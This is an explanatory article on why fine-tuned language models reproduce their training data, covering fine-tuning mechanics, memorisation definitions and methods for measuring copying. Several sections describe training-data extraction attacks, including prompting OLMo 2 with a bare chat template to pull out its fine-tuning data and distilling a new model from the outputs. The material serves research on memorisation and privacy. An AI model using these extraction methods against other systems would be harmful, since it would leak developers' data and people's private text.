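# Why fine-tuned language models reproduce their training data

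## What supervised fine-tuning is and what counts as reproducing its data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example responses to given prompts. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict general text, and is usually the first step in turning that model into an assistant. Fine-tuned models often repeat their examples. Sometimes they reproduce a whole response word for word, and sometimes they reuse only a phrase, layout or tone of voice when answering a question the example didn't address. Researchers have proposed several partly competing explanations.

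### Tokens, probabilities and base models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright and generative AI, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a".

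Pretraining sets these probabilities from a very large body of general text. The resulting base model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some stray calendar data. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. SFT explains only part of that difference, since Tülu 3 also went through later stages of post-training, but the main effect of SFT is to make a model answer in this format at all.

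### One example through one training step

An invented training example pairs the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" with the response "Great question! Blot the stain with cold water, then cover it with salt for ten minutes. Happy laundering!"

Software first wraps the pair in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Post-training usually introduces these markers. Lambert explains that when someone uses the finished model, the input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there until it produces an end token.

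The model processes the wrapped example in one pass and computes next-token probabilities at every position. Suppose that after "Blot the stain with" it gives 30% to "a", 20% to "cold" and 5% to "warm", and the example's next token is "cold". The training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the example's tokens become more probable. After this step, the probability of "cold" might be 24%, leaving less for all other tokens combined. The same adjustment also takes into account every other position in the response.

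The tokens of the prompt supply context but do not count towards the loss. Otherwise, the model may imitate the user. In *CoDAE* (2025), a project that adapted language models for tutoring, the model occasionally imitated the student's messages until the developers computed the loss only on the tutor's final message. Lambert notes that, apart from this masking, the loss is the same as in pretraining. The data and some settings differ. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the peak learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, was thirty times lower in SFT than in pretraining.

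During training, the model predicts each token from the example's own preceding tokens. Its top choice after "Blot the stain with" was "a", but it makes its next prediction from "Blot the stain with cold", because training uses the example's token instead of the model's choice. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it comes up often in the debate over copying. When the model is in use, no example supplies the tokens. If the program picks "warm", the model has to continue from "Blot the stain with warm", a prefix that the example never contained.

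This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Controllable AI* (2026), which treats generative models as dynamical systems, describes how small early errors can compound once a model continues its own text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, saying that training on outside text may fail to correct errors that arise only after prefixes the model has generated itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) goes much further, claiming that where the training data give no support, behaviour "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". That seems too strong, since models trained with teacher forcing routinely write long, coherent answers. The mismatch itself is not in dispute. An older remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces the example's tokens with the model's own during training.

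### Epochs, LoRA, temperature and reinforcement learning

One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and recipes differ in how many they use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models, ran SFT on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for two epochs. Each further epoch trains the model on the same tokens again. According to *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research is that repeating a text in training makes it easier to extract.

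Developers also choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA might train two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two matrices have 65,536 entries in total, and the 8 is called the "rank". On GPT-3 the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

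*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a typical small run, with three epochs over 10,000 instruction examples. The adapters had between 0.05% and 0.39% as many trainable weights as the 9-billion-parameter model. Larger adapters fitted the examples more closely, with the final training loss falling steadily from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32. Whether LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning depends on the set-up, as the results collected in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) show. Biderman and colleagues needed rank 256 to close the gap in instruction tuning on Llama 2 7B, while Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B by adapting every linear layer.

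The way the program picks tokens after training can also determine whether a copy appears. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour the most probable tokens and higher values make the probabilities more even. If the model gives each token of a fifty-token example response a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the whole response every time. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces it with a probability of 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about one in two hundred.

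Reinforcement learning (RL), which often follows SFT, trains the model on text it generates itself. The model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The rewards may come from a test of correctness or from a second model that predicts human preferences. In the *WildTrace* recipe, RL followed an intermediate stage of training on preference data and used eight sampled answers per prompt at temperature 1. Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update towards a specific response, whereas RL from human feedback works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Zhao and colleagues call learning from outside text off-policy and learning from the model's own text on-policy.

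### Four levels of reproduction

Suppose a model trains for several epochs on a collection of household tips that includes the red-wine example. It could later repeat that example in at least four ways, from the most literal to the loosest.

If a user asks how to get red wine out of wool and the model outputs the example's response down to "Happy laundering!", it has reproduced the exact text. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives a common definition, under which a text is "discoverably memorised" if the model, given the first part, continues with exactly the rest. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, applied a version of this test after a single epoch of fine-tuning on a million sequences. They prompted with fifty tokens and checked whether the model produced the next fifty. For Pythia 1.4B, the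 share of memorised sequences ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for Enron company emails. These figures are only a rough guide to SFT, because they trained on short passages of text rather than on prompts paired with responses.

A near copy keeps most of the wording but changes details: "Great question! Blot the stain with cold water, then cover it with baking soda for twenty minutes. Happy laundering!" The *New York Times* gave a real example in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Cooper and Grimmelmann print GPT-4's output beside the original article on New York City's taxi trade. GPT-4 changed "Its signature yellow cabs" to "its yellow cabs" and "fund priorities" to "fund key initiatives", and it left out a sentence about the $855 million the city earned. Hundreds of other words are the same. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that both exact and near copies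 often involve highly structured content such as factual summaries, software metadata and institutional prose.

A model can also repeat a single phrase or fact from its training data in an answer where it is wrong. When asked how to get candle wax off a tablecloth, the model recommends covering the wax with salt for ten minutes. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, produced this effect on purpose. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each built around one of twelve keywords, and inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and it also described sand and human skin as vermilion. The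 effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. It appeared in both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning.

Such a case is an error because of where the phrase appears. Developers want a model to use facts from its training in new answers, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues count it as a success when a model answers questions about facts that appeared in its training data only in documents.

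The loosest level is shared style or structure. Asked how to descale a kettle, the model outputs "Great question! Boil equal parts vinegar and water, then leave it for half an hour. Happy descaling!" The advice is new and fits the question, but the opening praise, the two-step instruction and the sign-off all follow the pattern of the training example. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews similar habits in current models, including praise for ordinary queries, headings in short exchanges and closing offers of more help. These habits illustrate shared style, but they may not come from supervised fine-tuning, since preference training also shapes style. Style is also the hardest level to trace to one source, because thousands of examples may have the same opening. Reproducing style is often intended, as when a developer fine-tunes a model on concise answers so that it will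 answer concisely.

These levels do not always occur together. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that models very often pick up facts and styles without storing any document word for word. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) altered the internal activity of a 2.8-billion-parameter model to make it produce fewer exact copies. At a weak setting, exact copies became rarer, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without matching it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that similarity may not come from copying, since two texts on the same subject will resemble each other anyway. Still, a low count of exact copies is poor evidence that a model has stopped reproducing its data in other ways.

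### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Writers often use "memorisation" for all of this, both for what a model contains and for how it behaves. Cooper and Grimmelmann separate these senses. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could, by any means, reconstruct from it an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is when a model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation where the user prompted the model in order to get the copy.

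When someone who only wants to save a wine-stained jumper asks the household-tips model for help and gets the training response, that is regurgitation. When a researcher types in the first half of that response to see whether the model will produce the second half, and it does, that is extraction. Both happen when the model generates text. Memorisation happens in training and is a property of the model, so the model may have memorised the response even if nobody ever asks about wine.

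The distinction matters in practice. OpenAI responded to the *Times* by calling the newspaper's prompts a misuse of the system, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that with enough squinting one could also read the newspaper off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes features of its training data, and that a prompt can bring out a text only if the model has stored it. This seems right for long passages, which a model would not produce by chance, but less clear for short or formulaic ones. It also explains why users may not see a memorised text. The fifty-token response with a one-in-two-hundred chance of appearing is in the model on every run, even though the user usually gets something else.

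Under these definitions, only exact text and near copies are evidence of memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the boundary with generated images. An image generator that returned a slightly grainy version of a particular training photograph had memorised it. A generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford is not evidence of memorisation, even though the character is recognisable, because no training image showed that scene. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include "factual" and "stylistic" memorisation. "Reproduction" is the safer term for the whole range because it describes the output and leaves open what the model has stored.

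### Four explanations

There are four proposed explanations for why fine-tuned models reproduce their examples. The first is that the training loss falls as the example's own tokens become more probable, so training favors copying. The second is that the model stores individual examples in its weights, and a suitable prompt can bring them out again. The third is that fine-tuning mainly teaches form, so a model keeps most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns a manner of answering from the examples. The fourth is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce answers but not to check them, so nothing stops a familiar phrase from appearing where it does not belong.

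All four can be true of the same model. The loss could favour copying and so cause the weights to store a few examples, while the model learned only a style from most of the training set. A missing check would then explain why the salt turned up on the candle wax.

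## How reproduction is detected and measured

How much training data a fine-tuned model seems to reproduce depends on what counts as a match. The strictest tests count only word-for-word continuations of a training text, while the loosest count any output that is close in meaning. In one experiment on OLMo 2, this choice changed the measured amount at least tenfold. Researchers also need a baseline for comparison, because a model that had copied nothing would still produce some text that resembled its training data.

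### Exact continuation

The standard test, which measures discoverable memorisation, checks whether a model given the first part of a training text (the prefix) produces exactly the rest (the suffix) under greedy decoding. Both parts are usually fifty tokens long. Using exact matches, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that copying increases with model size, prefix length and repetition in the training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026) that fifty tokens is also the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence of memorisation.

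Shorter suffixes produce more false positives. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised, so this is the false-positive rate. With fifty-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the later ones. Some long suffixes are also predictable, and *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as the alphabet and lists of dates.

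The test also misses some copies. If the household-tips model changes "ten minutes" to "twenty minutes" and repeats everything else, the test doesn't count the output as a copy. And since greedy decoding yields only one continuation per prefix, the test can miss the exact training text even when that text is more probable as a whole than the continuation produced.

### Probability over repeated samples

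Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found such a case in Pythia 12B. They gave the model the first fifty tokens of a training text, and greedy decoding matched the next 36. The next token in the training text was only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked another and never returned to the original. Every later token of the training text would have been the top choice if the model had chosen the correct token there. When the model instead sampled from the forty most likely tokens at each step, it produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

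Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of a copy directly. They run the model once over the full text and multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, without having to generate anything. If the product is q, the chance of at least one copy in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For the Pythia text, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one copy. The fifty-token response in the previous section, where each token has a probability of 90%, would need about 580 attempts for the same chance. The greedy test misses the Pythia text, which a user would see about once in six attempts, and reports the fifty-token response as a certain copy, although a user sampling at temperature 1 would rarely see it.

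The researcher still has to decide how many attempts are realistic. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit, since a developer may tolerate the leak of a stock phrase but not of someone's phone number. Their basic calculation also counts only the exact suffix, so it excludes a version that differs by a single comma.

### Near-verbatim search

To include near-exact copies in the measurement, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of every continuation that is nearly the same as the original. There are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a fifty-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two positions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate for rare copies can require around 100,000 attempts per text.

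Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe a method that needs less computation. Their program extends several continuations in parallel and keeps the twenty most probable at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of those that can be turned into the training text by inserting, deleting or substituting at most five tokens. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near copy, because the program may have dropped some near copies along the way. The method works well for memorised text because a fifty-token continuation with a total probability of 0.1% must average about 87% per token, so it stays close to the model's top choices throughout.

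For one sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact text a probability of 14.3%. Its greedy continuation differed only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. Together, the near copies and the exact text had a probability of at least 71.6%. The same researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data, with these results:

| Test | Exact text | Up to five token edits |
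|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of a match is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On 5,000 sequences from later Wikipedia articles, the rates stayed close to zero, so the extra matches are unlikely to be false positives. The usual test, which uses greedy decoding and requires an exact match, found less than a quarter as many matches as the broadest test. These rates are for pretraining data, but SFT examples could behave differently because the model is trained on them last and in another format.

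A test that allows five edits in fifty tokens detects copies with changed punctuation or a swapped word, but it misses a maths problem with new numbers throughout or a response that keeps the advice and rewords every sentence.

### Edit distance and embedding similarity

Researchers who don't know which training text a model might be copying have to work backwards, generating text freely and searching the training set for the closest match. One way to score a match is the normalised Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text A into text B, and dividing by the longer text's length puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

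similarity(A, B) = 1 − Levenshtein(A, B) / max(length of A, length of B)

The near copy of the red-wine response in the previous section replaced "salt" with "baking soda" and "ten" with "twenty". If we count in words for simplicity, that is three edits in nineteen words, or a similarity of 0.84. A common threshold for an approximate copy is 0.9, so this one would not qualify.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, argue that edit similarity is badly suited to fine-tuning data. In one of their examples, OLMo 2 13B generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The closest training example contains the same question, the same correct option (5184, listed as E) and nearly the same working, but the four wrong options and some of the words around the question differ. The pair's edit similarity is only 0.699.

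They scored the same pair with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each vector has magnitude one, and the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. The arithmetic pair scored 0.986.

Edit distance can also understate similarity when the model leaves text out. OLMo 2 generated a question about interest on a loan and gave only the answer. The closest training example had the same question followed by five options and a calculation. The embedding score was 0.97, but the edit similarity was 0.43 because the missing text counted as edits. Edit distance can even lead to the wrong source. For a generated question about putting out a fire with petrol, the closest match by edit distance was a training question about putting an elephant on a cupboard, with similar surrounding wording. The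 embedding search found the training question about petrol.

Embedding scores can also be high when the content differs. One generated question about a discount on saris scored 0.98 against its training example, although the model had changed the result of the calculation from 342 to 324 and chosen the wrong option. Some high scores reflect a shared format. One generated list of algebra exercises scored 0.95 against a training example that had the same odd phrases between the questions, such as "Teacher asked me this", but different equations throughout. Reproducing structure in this way would not count as memorisation under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition.

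### Extracting the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2

Barbero and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because its developers have published the training data, including an SFT set of 939,000 examples. The chat template first appears in post-training, so its markers might lead the model to produce text from that stage. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter model only the opening of the template, without a question, and let it write both the user's message and the reply at temperature 1. They repeated this up to a million times.

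They then removed the special tokens, embedded every output and every SFT example, and found the closest example for each output. They counted a pair as memorised if its similarity score was above 0.95, a threshold they chose after reading pairs at various scores. For comparison, they ran an edit-distance search on 100,000 outputs with a threshold of 0.9.

The embedding search found many more matches than the edit-distance search, which found almost none. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold. That estimate depends on their definition of memorisation, which includes patterns, templates and "semantic structure". Some of the additional matches are close copies with trivial changes, such as the arithmetic question, and others are new problems in an old format, such as the algebra list. The tenfold gap therefore arises partly because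 edit distance misses close copies and partly because the embedding search also counts reused formats. The paper doesn't count the two groups separately, and a different threshold would have given a different ratio.

When the researchers reversed the search and looked for the closest output to each SFT example, some examples had much closer matches than others. Examples were more likely to reappear if the SFT set contained several versions of the same problem, or if similar text had occurred in earlier stages of training. Both patterns could arise because repetition strengthens memorisation, or just because a common type of problem gives the model more chances to produce something similar.

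Barbero and colleagues then filtered about 930,000 extracted outputs with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the original SFT set. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (78.5% against 73.8%), and slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%). It did worse on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%), perhaps because the extracted data had few examples of such instructions.

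Successfully training a second model on a fine-tuned model's outputs is weak evidence that those outputs are copies of the fine-tuning data, because a large set of new problems of the same types, filtered by a strong model, might have trained the second model just as well. It is still a real loss for a developer whose advantage lies in its fine-tuning data, whether or not the outputs are copies.

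Surprisingly, a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) can also reproduce its training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers trained it with RL directly from the Qwen 2.5 base model. Barbero and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version the opening of its template and generated 100,000 outputs. Some contained training questions word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of a fourth-degree polynomial with five particular coefficients. The model then wrote its own reasoning, which was not in the dataset, and reached the correct answer.

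RL rewards answers and doesn't directly make questions more probable. Even so, many training questions were more probable after RL than in the base model, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. In a further test, the researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 7B model with RL on 57,000 questions, extracted 57,000 new questions from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The second model scored close to the first on four maths benchmarks.

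A similar puzzle arises in SFT, where models reproduce training questions even though the questions don't count towards the loss. Each training step changes the weights to make the answer more probable given the question. Barbero and colleagues speculate that the same step can also make the question itself more probable. It does so if the directions that raise the two probabilities overlap, meaning that their gradients have a positive dot product. Barbero and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

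### Held-out baselines

OLMo 2 trained on many thousands of maths problems in a limited number of formats. Even if it learned only the formats and wrote new problems in them, an embedding search through 939,000 examples would still find some close matches.

A held-out baseline can show how many close matches to expect if the model isn't copying. A researcher randomly splits the SFT examples into two halves, fine-tunes the model on only one, and compares its outputs with both. If the model has learned the general type of problem without copying, its outputs should be about as close to the unused half as to the training half. More close matches in the training half would show that training on those particular examples made a difference.

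Barbero and colleagues do not report such a baseline in their October 2025 paper. Their nearest comparison used the same model with only a start-of-text marker in place of the chat template. Over 1,000 outputs of each kind, the average best score was 0.857 without the template and 0.892 with it. The template does bring the outputs closer to the SFT data, as the researchers had predicted, but the test can't separate copying from a change of subject and format. The paper also prints two different problems about a professor that score 0.85 against each other, and two different problems about hiring a car that score 0.90. The average output was therefore about as close to its nearest training example as the problems in these pairs are to each other.

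Some matches are convincing despite this. In the arithmetic pair, the working in both texts has lost its exponent signs, so that 6⁴ appears as "64", and the same fragments of a broken fraction follow the answer. A model is unlikely to produce these faults independently. The polynomial with five matching coefficients is also hard to explain by chance. The model could have learned either text in earlier training, but that is a separate question. Other matches above the threshold are much weaker evidence of copying. In one pair, both texts are about a girl called Emily who grew four inches more than a sibling, but her starting height is 54 inches in one text and 55 in the other. This could be a slightly altered copy or a new instance of a problem that the training set contains in many versions. Estimating how often such a pair would occur without copying requires a baseline.

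Even a held-out set needs careful use. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) examined 29 small image generators whose copies they could count directly. Four produced many copies of training images, 24 produced essentially none, and one was borderline. For each generator, they mixed the training images with held-out images and repeatedly shuffled the "training" and "held-out" labels. A test detected copying if the difference between the two groups was much larger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

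One test measured how often a generated image's nearest neighbour was a training image. It detected all four generators that copied, but also flagged seven of the 24 that copied nothing. Those seven had overfitted, so their images were slightly closer to the training set without reproducing any of it. A second test, which counted only near-duplicates, flagged only the four that copied. Text may behave differently from small images, but average embedding scores have the same problem, because the average can rise when all outputs move slightly closer to the training data, even if none of them is a copy.

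Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use comparison texts to set the threshold for claiming memorisation. They score a suspected copy and many similar texts that the model never trained on the same way, and claim memorisation only if the suspected copy scores higher than nearly all the others. With 5,000 comparison texts, they can limit the false-positive rate to as little as 0.02%. The procedure limits false positives even when the test cannot detect memorisation. For example, if a researcher asks a chatbot to repeat a passage, it will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data, so the comparison texts score just as high and the researcher cannot claim memorisation.

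They also applied the idea to whole books. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they removed quotations of older texts from a later book by the same author, then set the threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage of that later book. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages were so improbable that extracting one could take longer than the age of the universe.

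For SFT, randomly splitting the data in half and training on only one half would supply the comparison texts. This would have been feasible for OLMo 2, since Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the full SFT set anyway. The main difficulty is near-duplicates. If each half contains a version of the Emily problem, the model can copy the version it trained on and appear to match the other, which makes the copying look smaller than it is.

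### Training without the example

A held-out set shows whether a model copies more than expected overall. To find out whether it depends on one particular example, a researcher can train it again without that example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as a difference between two averages:

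mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. To avoid retraining for every text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of the texts. Each text was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300 or so.

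In a collection of news articles, some unusual texts scored above 0.5, including a press release in capital letters and a recipe. Two notices about new stock options scored below 0.04. They came from a template, with a different company name and price in each, so models could predict one notice from the many others like it. An edit-distance search could easily have flagged such a notice as a copy of a particular training text.

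Suppose a developer trains the household-tips model again without the red-wine example. If the new model still recommends blotting the stain with cold water, the advice probably came from other examples or from pretraining. If it no longer writes "Happy laundering!", the sign-off probably came from that example. But if hundreds of examples end that way, the model will keep writing the sign-off after one is removed, even though it learned it from the fine-tuning data. The developer would have to remove the whole group to detect this. Counterfactual memorisation therefore misses the effects of repeated text and shared style, which may be the most common effects of SFT.

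Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They divide the probability of a suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after many random prefixes from the training data. A stock name like "John Doe" is fairly probable after many prefixes, so the ratio is low and they don't count it as memorised. On 50 text pairs, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest Llama and OPT models they studied, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would have labelled as memorised did not count as memorised under the new test.

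Those percentages suggest that many published rates are too high, though the check against retraining was small and used models of only 124 million parameters. The ratio can also misclassify predictable text as memorised. For example, the second half of the alphabet is very probable after the first half and very improbable after a random prefix, so the ratio would count it as memorised, although a model needs no particular training text to produce it.

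### Memorisation in bits

All these tests give either a yes or no, or a score for how similar two texts are. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much information a model holds about a text, based on how much the model helps compress it. A text to which the model assigns probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it takes to store.

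A text can be easy to predict for reasons other than memorisation. A model that can do arithmetic needs no stored copy to give the value of 2¹⁰⁰. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what a reference model can predict, ideally one that has learned the general patterns of the data. What remains is "unintended memorisation", which comes to:

log₂ (probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

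The value is zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the fine-tuned model does. In the fifty-token household response, the fine-tuned model gives each token a probability of 90%, so it needs about 8 bits to encode the response. If a reference model gives each token 25%, it needs 100 bits, so the fine-tuned model holds about 92 bits of information about that response. Unlike a copying test, this measure detects partial memorisation, where the model has learned something about an example but cannot recite it.

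Morris and colleagues measured the limit of what a model can store by training small models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised individual samples until they approached this capacity, then relied more on general patterns. With small training sets, the models could complete every training text from a 32-token prefix. With very large sets free of duplicates, they completed training texts no more often than unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining successful completions entirely to generalisation.

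Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to using this result against extraction tests in general. They argue that near-duplicates may have remained among the unseen texts, and that a negative result for one procedure doesn't undermine a properly calibrated claim from another. Both groups still agree that a match means little until one knows how predictable the text was.

Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their figures don't measure how much a model memorises in SFT. Their method could still apply there, but the results would depend heavily on the choice of reference model. The same base model fine-tuned on different examples of the same kind would be a better reference than the base model alone. The base model lacks the assistant format, so comparing against it would count everything that SFT taught about layout and tone as memorisation of each example.

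### Token shift

Another measure compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, without using the training set. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced it to study what post-training changes. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The fine-tuned model first answers a prompt with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the researcher gives the base model the prompt and everything the fine-tuned model has written so far, then checks where the fine-tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions. The position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

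A high share of unshifted tokens means that the base model would mostly have chosen the same tokens, given the same preceding text. In the original study, the share was 77.7% for a chat model that had also gone through RL. Because the comparison uses the preceding text, a phrase that comes entirely from fine-tuning can show up as a single shifted token, and a long copied passage as only a handful. Suppose the household-tips model opens with "Great question!" and the base model would have ranked "Great" fortieth. That token is shifted. But once "Great" is in place, the base model may well rank "question" first, which makes the second token unshifted.

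Ranks also don't capture changes in probability. If SFT raises every token of a fifty-token response from 40% to 99%, and each was already the top choice, all fifty positions count as unshifted, even though the chance of sampling the whole response at temperature 1 rises from about one in 10²⁰ to 60%. Ghosh and colleagues also recorded the base model's probability for each token, which would reveal such a change.

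A shifted token need not be a copy. A model fine-tuned to answer in French would show many shifted tokens on English prompts, even if every sentence it wrote was new. Token shift can show where fine-tuning changed an answer, but finding out whether the new words came from a particular example requires searching the training set.

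## The view that copying is what the training loss asks for

According to the first of the four explanations, the training loss favours copying, so a model that repeats its examples is working as designed. The argument is mostly mathematical, and it predicts that a perfectly trained model repeats each pattern at the same rate as it appears in the data, whether the pattern is sound advice, a cliché or a mistake.

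### The loss and its minimum

For a prompt x and a training response y, the loss has one term per token:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token of the response, given the prompt and the first token. When the household-tips model gives "cold" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). After a training step raises the probability to 24%, the token adds 1.43. The terms sum to −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability of the whole response. Researchers call this loss the cross-entropy.

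To see which model has the lowest average loss, suppose that the responses to a given prompt come from a distribution q, so that q(y) is the share of responses that are y. The average loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the responses are. It doesn't involve the model, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(y) equals q(y) for every response. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the data exactly.

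The formula doesn't measure whether a response is true or useful. If 5% of the training responses about washing wool recommend hot water, which shrinks wool, the model with the lowest loss recommends hot water 5% of the time. A model that gave this advice a probability of zero would have an infinite loss.

### A phrase in 60% of examples

Suppose 60% of the household tips open with "Great question!" and the rest go straight to the answer. If the model gives the phrase a probability of 60%, its average loss on this choice is 0.673. At 50% the loss is 0.693, and at 90% it is 0.984. Using the phrase too rarely or too often raises the loss, so the ideal model opens with it in 60% of its answers at temperature 1.

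Lower temperatures exaggerate the majority. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring them:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%

If each token of "Great question!" is the most likely next token, greedy decoding always picks the phrase. A user could therefore see it at the top of every answer even if the model had learned exactly how often it opens answers in the training data.

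The effect grows when a response involves several such choices. With ten independent choices, each with a 60% majority option, only 0.6% of the training responses take the majority option every time. About 2.5% of the model's responses do at temperature 0.5, and all of them do under greedy decoding, so the model's output can be more typical of the training set than almost any response in it.

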